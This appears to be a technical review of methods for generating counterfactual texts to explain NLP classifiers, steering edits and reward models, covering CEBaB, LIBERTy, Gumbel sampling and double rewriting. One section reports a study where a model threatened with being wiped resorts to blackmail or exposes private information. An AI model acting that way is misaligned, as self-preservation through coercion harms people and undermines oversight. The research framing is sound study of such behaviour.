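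Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models also improved on new kinds of prompts. But when the researchers trained two small models on each other's behaviour, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The training apparently taught the models facts about a model's behaviour without giving them any special access to their own workings.

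None of these studies compares a newer model's edits with the true smallest ones. For the house table, this comparison would take only 1,600 short questions and 1,600 edit requests. In practice, a program could also let the model test its draft edits in fresh conversations, so it would not have to predict its own answers.

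## Comparing text edits with counterfactuals from a known causal model

Nobody can build a lookup table like those in the previous section for restaurant reviews or CVs. Researchers have instead compared edits to such texts with edits written by people and, more recently, with texts from an artificial process whose equations the researchers wrote. Prompted language models did well in the first comparison and badly in the second.

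### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rewrite OpenTable restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the meal changed and everything else stayed the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. In their toy example, a worker makes the service positive in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" by changing "but rude waiter" to "and friendly waiter." The edits turned 2,299 original reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the edited aspect had the requested value.

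Such pairs let us estimate the individual causal concept effect, which is the effect of changing one feature (a "concept" in these papers) on a model's output for one particular text:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x).

Here do(C = c′) sets the feature C to its new value c′, and U = u holds fixed everything else that shaped the text, such as the diner, the evening and the writing style. The E averages over any remaining randomness. Nobody has the true counterfactual review, so the human edit x′ takes its place, and the estimate is f(x′) − f(x). If the model gives a probability for each star rating, the effect is a list of five changes in probability.

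Averaging the change in star rating over many reviews gives the average treatment effect. The table shows how many stars a review gains when an aspect changes from negative to positive, based on people's ratings and on the predictions of a BERT classifier trained on the original reviews.

| Aspect | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
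| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT responds to food and noise much as people do, but it exaggerates the importance of service and ambiance.

### Borrowing a similar review

Explanation methods need a cheaper source of x′ than human editors. Matching uses a real text that already has the other value, much as a medical researcher compares a treated patient with an untreated one of the same age. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) compares matching with edits made by prompting a language model. In its toy example, the match for the lobster review is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The match praises the food, ambiance and service, as the edited review should, but a different diner wrote it about a different restaurant.

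Abraham and colleagues had already tried a simple version that picks a random review with the right combination of aspects. It did better than nearly all the published explanation methods they tested.

Both papers score a method by how far its estimated effect lies from the effect measured with the human edit. Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into bad, average and good, and the friendlier waiter changes the three probabilities by (−0.4, +0.2, +0.2). A method that estimates (−0.1, +0.05, +0.05) has the right direction but only a quarter of the size. Its scores are:

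- cosine distance, which compares only the directions: 0;
- Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between the two lists: 0.37;
- norm difference, which compares only the lengths of the lists: 0.37.

The error distance is the average of the three, here 0.24, and a perfect estimate scores 0. If the same small estimate had the opposite signs, the cosine distance would be 2 and the average 0.99. Getting the direction wrong therefore greatly increases the error, even when the effect is tiny.

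Order-faithfulness is less demanding. Gat and colleagues require a method to rank one change above another exactly when its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues later turned this into a score. They subtract one change's true effect from the other's, do the same with the estimated effects, and calculate the share of entries whose signs agree. Suppose a quieter dining room changes the probabilities by (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1), but the method estimates (−0.05, −0.05, +0.1). The waiter's true effect minus the true noise effect is (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1), while the estimated difference is (−0.05, +0.1, −0.05). Two of the three signs agree, so the score is 0.67. Random signs would score about 0.5.

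### Edits beat matching on the reviews

Gat and colleagues tested both approaches on five classifiers and all 24 possible changes of one aspect. They generated edits with ChatGPT and with a T5 model they fine-tuned on crowd workers' edits. Their best matching method also uses ChatGPT, but only in training. It learns to represent reviews as lists of numbers, so that each review is close to its correct edits and valid matches and far from edits that changed the wrong aspect. It then picks the nearest review from a pool. The table shows the error distances.

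| Source of the comparison text | One text | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by T5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching with a network trained to predict the stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Even without examples, ChatGPT's edits had a much lower error than the best matches. When the researchers added the human edits to the pool, the matching error fell to 0.09, so the main problem with matching was that the pool seldom contained a close enough review. Matching is still attractive for large jobs because it is up to 1,000 times faster.

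Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful whenever the model's average prediction is the same for the approximations as for the true counterfactuals. An extra change made in every edit, such as correcting the spelling, can break that condition.

### A CV written from equations

LIBERTy, the benchmark that Toker and colleagues released in January 2026, replaces the human editor with a structural causal model. It has three datasets: interviews with nurses, where the classifier predicts workplace violence; forum posts about symptoms, where it predicts a disease; and personal statements from CVs, where it predicts the candidate's quality. Each has eight or nine variables, including the label. The process has four steps:

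1. Sample the features. An equation calculates each one from its causes and a random noise term, and rounds the result to a category.
2. Draw a persona and a template. For a CV, the persona supplies a reason for choosing the job, a skill and a family anecdote. The template supplies a structure that Gemini, Google's language model, extracted from a real personal statement.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from the features, persona and template, always choosing the most probable next word (deterministic decoding). GPT-4o doesn't see the causal graph.
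4. For the counterfactual, keep the noise, persona and template. Change one feature, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

The persona and template act as noise terms for the writing. Without them, deterministic decoding would produce the same generic text for every candidate with the same features. Random word choice would add variety, but the two versions of a candidate's text could then contain unrelated stories unless the random draws were also held fixed, as in the next section.

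The table uses the paper's equations to show what happens when the gender of a white woman in the 33–44 age group changes to male. The equations code her race as 2, her age as 1 and her gender as 0, which changes to 1. The noise values were chosen for this example.

| Feature | Equation, before rounding | Noise | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 0.2 | 1.4: bachelor's | 1.8: master's |
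| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.5 | 1.3: 6–10 years | 1.6: 11–25 years |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.25 × age + 0.45 × education + noise | 0.25 | 0.95: medium | 1.4: medium |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.35 | 0.15: no | 0.35: no |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | −0.2 | 0.1: no | 0.4: no |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | −0.2 | 0.4: not recommended | 1.0: potential hire |

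Changing the person's gender from woman to man affects their other attributes only by adding a degree, which in turn raises work experience. GPT-4o writes one statement for a woman with a bachelor's degree and another for a man with a master's and more experience, using the same persona and template for both. The reference effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two statements.

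Thirteen graduates checked a sample of the texts. They found that 94% of the intended feature values were stated or implied, but only 85% in the CVs. They also rated how plausible it was that the same person had written both texts in a pair in two parallel worlds. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5 for the pairs, and 4.1 for the CV pairs.

### The ranking reverses

Toker and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the original texts. Their prompt named the feature to change, the confounders to keep fixed, and the mediators that might need adjusting. The best of the five matching methods used DeBERTa, a BERT-like language model, after they had trained it to predict the label. This method chose texts that had the new value of the feature and whose DeBERTa representations were most similar to the original's. The table compares Gemini's edits with this matching method on all the data, on each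 dataset, and for three of the five models they explained.

| Results for | Edits: error | Edits: order | Matching: error | Matching: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Workplace violence | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Disease | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| CVs | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
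| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

An order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what random signs would give. For Llama 3.1 on the disease data, the edits scored only 0.10, far lower than guessing would give. The edits may have systematically reversed the order, or the score may count ties as disagreements when an edit leaves the prediction unchanged.

The winning method does well partly because it resembles the models it explains. Its error is lowest for DeBERTa, where the matcher and the classifier are the same kind of network trained on the same task. Its error is much higher for GPT-4o, and for GPT-4o on CVs the edits had the lowest error of any method (0.43, against 0.50 for this kind of matching). But the other four matching methods also beat the edits on average. Even matching by general sentence similarity scored 0.49 on error and 0.65 on order-faithfulness.

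The matching methods also averaged three texts per estimate, while the edit prompt specified one. This probably explains little of the gap, since averaging ten edits instead of using one lowered the error on the restaurant reviews by only 0.02 to 0.04.

The matching methods also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Matching with a network trained to predict the label was no better than a random choice on the restaurant reviews, but it did best on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that such a network learns which texts are similar in ways that matter for the task. That should also have helped on the restaurant reviews, so some other difference between the benchmarks must explain the change in ranking.

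### Imitating an editor

Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by how each benchmark obtained its reference texts. CEBaB's crowd workers started from a finished review and changed only what they had to. A prompted model does the same, so a good score on CEBaB shows that the model edits as people do. LIBERTy gets its reference texts by rerunning the whole process that generated the original, which neither people nor prompted models do when they edit.

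Two of the earlier results fit this account. T5, which was trained on the crowd workers' own edits, was the best editor on the restaurant reviews, although its lead over ChatGPT was small. Gat and colleagues built a second test from tweets, in which the edits changed the writer's apparent age, gender or job. This test used GPT-4's edits as references, and ChatGPT's edits again beat the best matching method, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59. Edits can therefore beat matching when a language model writes the references, as long as those references are edits too.

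The account is less convincing as a claim about causal knowledge. Toker and colleagues argue that the edits reflect rough assumptions about what causes what, instead of the mechanism behind the data. If that were the main problem, the edits should have scored best on the disease data, where few symptoms affect others, but they scored worst. The disease causes all seven symptoms, and only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom (headache), so a correct edit to any of the other five changes only that symptom.

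### GPT-4o as the author of the references

The disease results more likely arise because GPT-4o rewrites more than the changed feature. In the CV pair that Toker and colleagues print, the only feature changed is socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the second version also mentions leading teams, increasing client engagement and raising brand visibility, none of which is in the first. These look like off-target changes under the definition in the opening section, but the benchmark counts them as part of the effect because GPT-4o is part of the process.

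This puts the edits at a disadvantage. Gemini's edits add its own wording to a text by GPT-4o, whereas GPT-4o wrote every text in the matching pool. Three of the five classifiers were trained only on GPT-4o's texts, so they may react to the change of author. The two kinds of text may also differ when a symptom is absent. When a patient no longer feels weak, the process drops weakness from the list it gives GPT-4o. An editor might instead write "I don't feel weak", and a classifier could still react to the word "weak".

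Toker and colleagues' results don't separate a failure to follow the causal model from a difference in writing style. They don't report having GPT-4o make the edits, which would show how much the choice of writer matters, or rewording the originals without changing any feature, which would show the effect of rewording alone.

### Invented causes

The causal graphs simplify reality, and the numbers in the equations are invented. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation has to be faithful to the model it explains, regardless of how the world works. They are right that the model's response to two given texts is a fact about the model. For example, GPT-4o had no training on these CVs, and changing the candidate's gender shifted its probabilities by a total of only 0.21, compared with the 0.37 that the opening section gave for the quality label.

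But the equations also determine which counterfactual is correct. If gender had no effect on education, the correct counterfactual for our candidate would keep her bachelor's degree. Gemini has no information that these equations give men more education, or that more education brings more work experience. It might reasonably give a candidate with more education less work experience, because a longer time at university leaves less time for work. The matching methods use 500 texts from the process, which contain these invented patterns, while Gemini has only general knowledge. Someone with many labelled CVs from the employer they are studying has the kind of data the matching methods use, but someone with a single CV has to rely on general knowledge, as Gemini does.

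No method can recover the reference text with certainty, even if it knows the causal model's equations. Our candidate has a bachelor's degree, so her education noise must lie between −0.7 and 0.3. The male version gets a master's only if the noise is above −0.1, and nothing in her CV shows whether it is. This uncertainty also limits matching, so it doesn't explain why the edits did worse than matching.

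### Answering a different question

LIBERTy's references measure the total effect of a change. An edit that changes only the gender would therefore score badly because it measures a different effect, even though such an edit suits some of the tests in the opening section. This would be a decisive objection if the prompt had told Gemini to keep everything else fixed, but the main prompt said that mediators might need to change.

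Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs, using three trained classifiers.

| Prompt | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Names only the change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| "Fix All" | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fixes confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fixes confounders, lets mediators change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

They call the last prompt the best and use it everywhere else, but "Fix All" scores better on both measures. It is also unclear what "Fix All" tests, because they describe it as keeping all other features fixed but tell the model in the printed prompt that some may need adjusting. The choice of prompt matters far less than the choice between editing and matching. The best matching method scored 0.28 and 0.79 on the same classifiers.

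Allowing a model to change a mediator also doesn't specify how large the change should be. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make a patient's cough milder and mentioned that a cough can affect a sore throat. One version left the sore throat almost as it was, and another reduced it to a slight soreness. They warn that a language model may lack information about how often one symptom leads to the other, and suggest weighting several edits by that probability.

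A direct test would give the editor the recalculated features, for example "male, master's degree, 11–25 years of experience", so that it only had to write the text. If the error then fell to the level of matching, the earlier edits had failed because the editor didn't know the equations. If the error stayed high, the cause would be the difference between revising a text and writing it again.

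## Regenerating text with the model's randomness held fixed

LIBERTy used deterministic decoding, so its texts didn't depend on chance. But a language model usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. To find out what it would have written if only the prompt had been different, we have to reuse the same random numbers.

### Scores plus noise

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a word's probability is proportional to exp(score). (Models really work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) The Gumbel-max trick draws from exactly these probabilities by adding random noise to each score and picking the word with the largest total:

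next word = argmax (score + noise).

Each noise value is −log(−log V), where V is a random number between 0 and 1. These values follow a Gumbel distribution and mostly lie between −1 and 3.

Suppose a model is writing a restaurant review from a prompt that mentions a rude waiter, and has reached "The food was". We edit the prompt to make the waiter friendly, then add a free dessert, keeping the random noise the same each time.

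| Word | Noise | Rude waiter | Friendly waiter | Friendly waiter, free dessert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.1 | 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| fine | 1.5 | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| superb | 0.4 | 0.0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 |
| Result | | fine | fine | superb |

With the friendly waiter, "superb" is the most probable word, at 51%, but reusing the old noise still produces "fine". The word changes only with the free dessert.

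With Gumbel noise, a word can replace the original only if its probability has risen by a larger factor than the original's. This property is called counterfactual stability, and some other ways of drawing a word lack it. For example, we could lay the words along a line, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick the word at a random point. Suppose "awful" has 40%, "fine" 30% and "superb" 30%. The point 0.45 then gives "fine". If a new prompt changes the probabilities to 50%, 40% and 10%, the same point gives "awful", although the probability of "fine" has risen by a larger factor.

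Both methods give every word the right probability, so no collection of unpaired texts can show which is correct. They differ only in which texts they pair. *TACC* (2026) notes that the pairing depends on how the noise is defined, which is a modelling choice. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use a theorem to defend choosing Gumbel noise. If a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to each score, and there are at least three options, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. The theorem does not cover samplers that work without adding noise to scores.

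Researchers who run the model themselves can build a sampler that reuses the same random noise when it regenerates text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) did this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, saving the state of the random number generator at every step. They had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged from the original after a few words with new noise, but matched it for more than a sentence with the same noise. Even with the same noise, the plot later changed, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everyone.

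Chatzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to a name. Another likely reason is that each noise value belongs to a position in the text. Suppose a large value helped make "island" the tenth word. If the new version has one extra word before that point, the value still favours "island" as the tenth word, although it now belongs eleventh. After the first change in length, much of the shared noise does little more than new noise would to keep the two texts similar.

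Holding the noise fixed can still reveal effects that don't show up in group averages. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model generate census records for 114 people, and the men and women had the same median income. When they switched the sex in a record and regenerated the rest, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

### Inferring the noise behind a finished text

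If we have only the finished text, we don't know the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that would have produced it, which is the abduction step from the opening section. Their method, hindsight sampling, does this for each word of the text:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(score).
2. Draw a total for every other word from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's score and cut off at the winning total.
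3. Subtract the scores from the totals to get the noise.

In the example with the rude waiter, the shift for the winning total is log(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.41. One draw might give "fine" a total of 2.5 and the others 2.1 and 0.4, which gives the noise in the table. Another draw would give different noise, so one text has many possible counterfactuals. Across all the noise consistent with "fine", making the waiter friendly leaves the word unchanged 76% of the time and changes it to "superb" 24% of the time. With new noise, the model would write "fine" for the friendly waiter only 31% of the time.

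The less probable a word was, the larger the noise inferred for it. For a word with probability p, this noise averages 0.58 − log p, which is about 1.3 for a probability of 50% and 7.5 for one in a thousand. A misspelling such as "restarant" would therefore survive most changes to the prompt. This helps avoid off-target changes, but it can also preserve words that should change.

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Gumbel Machine*, where they used hindsight sampling to rewrite students' work to a requested score. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate student writing and reused the noise from each student's summary. The rewrites were very similar to the originals (0.795, where 1 is identical), but their scores had no relation to the ones requested (agreement of −0.026, where 1 is perfect). Further training on pairs of texts with the right and wrong scores raised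 agreement to 0.668 and lowered similarity to 0.391. Without the reused noise, the same trained model reached 0.688 agreement and 0.324 similarity, so reusing the noise made only a modest difference on summaries. On longer essays, it raised similarity from 0.224 to 0.477 but lowered agreement from 0.608 to 0.404.

McNichols and colleagues also scaled the noise down to a tenth or a twentieth of its inferred size. Scaling the noise is a convenient way to adjust how similar the new text is to the original, but the result is no longer what the model would have written with the same random draws.

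### Side effects of steering and knowledge editing

The prompt isn't the only thing one can change. Ravfogel and colleagues altered the model itself and asked what it would then have written. They tested three kinds of intervention:

- MEMIT, which edits a fact by adjusting some of the model's weights. They moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL, and koalas from Australia to New Zealand in another.
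- Steering, which changes the model's internal numbers as it writes. One version was meant to make Llama 3 8B more truthful. Another, MiMiC, transforms the numbers for men's biographies so that their average and spread match those for women's.
- Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and is meant to have broad effects.

For each intervention, Ravfogel and colleagues gave the original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had it continue each one by up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise behind each continuation and used it to regenerate the text with the altered model. The unaltered model would reproduce every sentence exactly from that noise, so any difference is due to the intervention. Few of the sentences have anything to do with the Louvre, koalas or gender, so a narrow intervention should leave nearly all of them unchanged.

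MEMIT was the most precise, with an edit distance of 10–15%. In the random samples shown in the paper, each of the two MEMIT models left four of five continuations unchanged, while the steered and instruction-tuned models changed all 20. For instance, steering Llama for gender changed the stated location of a moth species from Sri Lanka to New Guinea.

These distances measure how much the text changed, not how much the model changed. If an intervention gives each word a 1% chance of changing, 22% of 25-word continuations will contain at least one change (1 − 0.99²⁵), and everything after the first change can differ too. A very small shift in the scores can therefore produce a quite different sentence, though that difference still matters to someone who has to rely on the text.

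Ravfogel and colleagues also regenerated 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. The prompts may explain part of the shortfall, since three of the 13 already contained the word "Paris", which the edited model could not replace. When the edit worked, it often changed other things too. In one text, the founding of the Louvre "in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre" became "in 1108 by Pope Hadrian".

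Gender steering did worse in the five professor biographies that the paper prints for GPT2-XL. None changed from a man's to a woman's. One assistant professor's field changed from education to microbiology while the pronoun stayed "he", and a neuroscientist changed from "she" to "he", the opposite of the intended direction. Five examples can't establish a success rate, but they show that an intervention can have large off-target effects without making the intended change.

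### Decoding an altered representation

*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same kind of intervention on a finished text. It converts a short biography into a list of numbers, changes the gender with MiMiC and decodes the altered list into words. The decoder produces a text, converts it into numbers, compares them with the altered list and revises the text, up to 20 times. The method doesn't carry over any sampling noise, so the other information about the person in the list is supposed to keep the rest of the biography the same.

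The gender change usually worked. Human readers judged 82% of the women's biographies to be about men after the edit, up from 3% before. For the men's biographies, the share judged to be about women rose from 10% to 86%.

The edits also changed more than names and pronouns. When biographies of male doctors were changed to female, "Dr." often became "Ms". Words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more common in biographies changed to female, and "developer" became more common in those changed to male. These shifts show what the model associates with gender, which is one of the method's purposes, but they would be off-target changes in a test of a hiring program.

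Some of the changes come from the imperfect decoder and are unrelated to gender. Even when Avitan and colleagues decoded the lists without altering them, numbers and places sometimes changed, and the average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 105 to 53. The decoder therefore fails what amounts to a composition test. To remove the average effect of decoding, they compare word frequencies in the edited biographies with those in the unedited reconstructions, but this can't correct individual biographies.

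Adding the edited biographies to the training data made a profession classifier fairer. The gap between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 14.3 to 12.1 points. Deleting pronouns and other signs of gender instead reduced the gap further, to 11.2. Only a stronger version of the edit, which tends to add stereotypes, reduced it more, to 10.6.

### Keeping the meaning instead of the noise

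Reusing the same noise makes a model favour the word it chose before, even if that word means something else in the new context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure. A player meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. The reused noise makes "2" more likely, which pushes a cautious player towards a reckless choice.

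Their alternative is to carry over a feature of the action, such as whether it is cautious. The method has three steps:

1. Label the original action, and infer the noise behind that label instead of the noise behind the words.
2. Use this noise to work out which labels are likely in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions available there, with probability proportional to P(label | action) · P(action).

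If the label is "cautious", and running from the lion and hiding from it are both cautious, the method chooses between them in proportion to how likely the model already was to pick each. It needs only samples from the model, whereas using Gumbel noise requires access to the model's scores. Its drawbacks are that it takes many samples and that someone has to decide which feature matters.

Pona and colleagues repeated the gender steering of GPT2-XL on 250 biographies, with the person's profession as the label. The table shows how often the most likely label changed. For the second and third rows, they replaced the last word of a prompt based on a Reddit comment and tracked the emotion of the continuation.

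| Model and label | Same noise | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, profession | 40% | 4% |
| GPT2-XL, emotion | 32% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, emotion | 37% | 5% |

In one example, keeping the noise fixed gave a reporter from New Jersey a law degree, while keeping the meaning fixed left the reporter a journalist. The advantage was smaller when a language model chose the labels instead. For emotional text from Llama, the label changed in 67% of cases with the noise fixed and 41% with the meaning fixed.

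The rates are low partly because the method selects texts by the same label that the test checks. Pona and colleagues count a changed profession as a failure of the counterfactual, while Ravfogel and colleagues count it as a side effect of steering. If steering makes the model write about different professions, a method that holds the profession fixed will hide that effect. Such a method is therefore the worse choice for auditing the steering, though it is the better one for producing a female journalist's biography to match a male journalist's.

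### Edited and resampled reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers often edit that reasoning to see which steps matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such edits with sentences the model produced itself. In one scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon, and some models respond with blackmail. In a second scenario, the misbehaviour is exposing someone's private information.

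The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For others, they had the model continue its own reasoning from the chosen point many times and picked continuations with the desired meaning. They did not hold the noise fixed. One can instead measure a sentence's effect by generating many continuations and comparing how often each outcome occurs.

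The first three kinds of sentence had effects close to zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or the exposure. The results were similar at randomly chosen points in the reasoning.

An edit the model would not have written can therefore make a real cause look unimportant. Suppose genuine doubt lowers the blackmail rate from 60% to 20%. If the model ignores or overrides an inserted doubt three times out of four, the measured rate will fall only to 50% (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20), and doubt will appear to have a quarter of its real effect.

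Inserted sentences usually had an immediate effect. In the blackmail scenario, 65% of the handwritten ones changed the plan within the next few words, compared with 67% of the resampled ones. Most of the difference between the two kinds must therefore arise later, probably because the reasoning drifts back to its earlier course.

A model has no record of who wrote a sentence in its reasoning, so identical sentences in the same place must have identical effects. The difference between inserted and resampled sentences must come from what they say and how well they fit. Choosing sentences with high probability under the model did not eliminate this difference. When Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write insertions with access to the model's word probabilities, the results were still weaker than with resampling.

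Deleting a sentence can understate its effect too, because the model may express the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the reasoning. When they removed sentences this thoroughly, those that set out a plan had some of the largest effects on whether the model resorted to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect. Inserting them also made little difference, even when they were resampled, so resampling doesn't make every sentence look important.

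The advantage of resampling was less clear on maths problems. 32% of resampled sentences had no apparent effect on the reasoning that followed, compared with only 9% of handwritten ones, although the average effect of resampled sentences was slightly larger (3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

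## Rewriting twice to cancel unwanted changes

Reusing a model's random noise requires control over how it picks words, which users of commercial models usually lack. Rewriting each text twice doesn't require that control. The rewriter still makes unwanted changes, but it makes them in both of the texts being compared, so they can cancel.

### What a reward model rewards

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to train a language model to give answers that score well. If the reward model has learned to give long answers higher scores than helpful ones, the language model will learn to write long answers.

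This is hard to check because helpful answers are often longer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rewrite answers and estimate how much one feature, such as length or sentiment, changes the score. GPT-4o may also correct the spelling, as in the tidied edit in the opening section, which changes the score too.

### Three estimates of the same effect

Let R(y) be the score of an answer *y*, and let W be 1 if the answer has the target feature and 0 if it doesn't. Re(y, w) is *y* rewritten so that W = w.

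The naive estimate needs no rewriting:

average R(y) where W = 1, minus average R(y) where W = 0.

It gives the feature credit for everything that tends to come with it. The single-rewrite estimate compares each answer with its own edit instead:

- if W = 1: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

The double-rewrite estimate, RATE, replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

- if W = 1: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
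- if W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The mean over all answers estimates the average treatment effect. The mean for answers that started with the feature can differ from the mean for those that started without it. For example, removing helpfulness may lower a reward model's score more than adding it raises the score.

In one of the paper's examples, the feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to its score. A review that starts with a vowel scores −7.6. GPT-4o changes the opening and tidies the text, and the score rises to −5.6. When GPT-4o restores the opening vowel, the score stays at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that opening vowels lower the reward model's score. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

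The method works here because the second rewrite doesn't restore the original. That result would fail a reversibility test for images, but RATE works only if both rewrites contain the same corrections.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues make two assumptions about the off-target changes:

1. They don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o makes a review positive or negative, its wording and punctuation come from the same distribution, whatever the original looked like.
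2. They add to the score without interacting with anything else. Correct spelling, for example, is worth as much in a positive review as in a negative one.

The score is then A(w) + S. A(w) depends on the target feature and on what the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and S depends on the style. Call the style term S₀ for the original, S₁ for the first rewrite and S₂ for the second. For an answer that starts with the feature, the estimates are:

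single: [A(1) + S₀] − [A(0) + S₁] = A(1) − A(0) + (S₀ − S₁)

double: [A(1) + S₂] − [A(0) + S₁] = A(1) − A(0) + (S₂ − S₁)

S₁ and S₂ have the same average, so their difference averages to zero over many answers. S₀ comes from the original writer, so its average may differ from the rewriter's.

Suppose praise adds 0.5 to the restaurant review's score and correct spelling adds 0.1. The original scores 0.2. The first rewrite, which makes the review positive, scores 0.8, and the second, which makes it negative again, scores 0.3. The difference between the original and the first rewrite is 0.6, which includes the effect of corrected spelling. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.5, the correct effect of sentiment, because both are spelled correctly.

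If the second assumption fails, RATE measures the effect only for text that the rewriter has cleaned up. Suppose the misspelling lowers the score by 0.1 in a negative review but by 0.3 in a positive one. A perfectly edited review would keep the misspelling and score 0.5, so the true effect of sentiment on this review would be 0.3. RATE would still give 0.5, the effect on a correctly spelled review.

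### Typing errors and first letters

Errors from single rewrites can also average out. If tidying improved every answer equally, the estimate would be too low for answers that start with the feature and too high by the same amount for the rest. These errors would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of both, but they don't cancel when one group is untidier than the other.

Reber and colleagues' test with first letters has this pattern. They print ten film reviews with scores from ArmoRM, a reward model. The three that start with a vowel contain scrambled words such as "tilte", "aws" and "yoru", and the other seven contain none. These are the averages for the ten reviews, whose scores all lie between 0.05 and 0.11:

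| Original starts with | Reviews | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vowel | 3 | −0.0208 | +0.0001 |
| A consonant | 7 | +0.0025 | +0.0017 |

With one rewrite, an opening vowel seems to lower the misspelled reviews' scores by 0.02, a large amount on this scale. With two rewrites, the effect nearly disappears. Ten reviews are only an illustration, but here we know the right answer should be close to zero, whereas we rarely know the right answer for features such as helpfulness.

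### When the direction matters

The first assumption is the easier one to break. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that some reward models prefer answers with exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Suppose GPT-4o adds an exclamation mark whenever it makes a review positive and removes it whenever it makes a review negative. Suppose also that the mark adds 0.5 to the reward and that the true effect of positive sentiment is 1.

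| Original | Original's score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | One-rewrite estimate | Two-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
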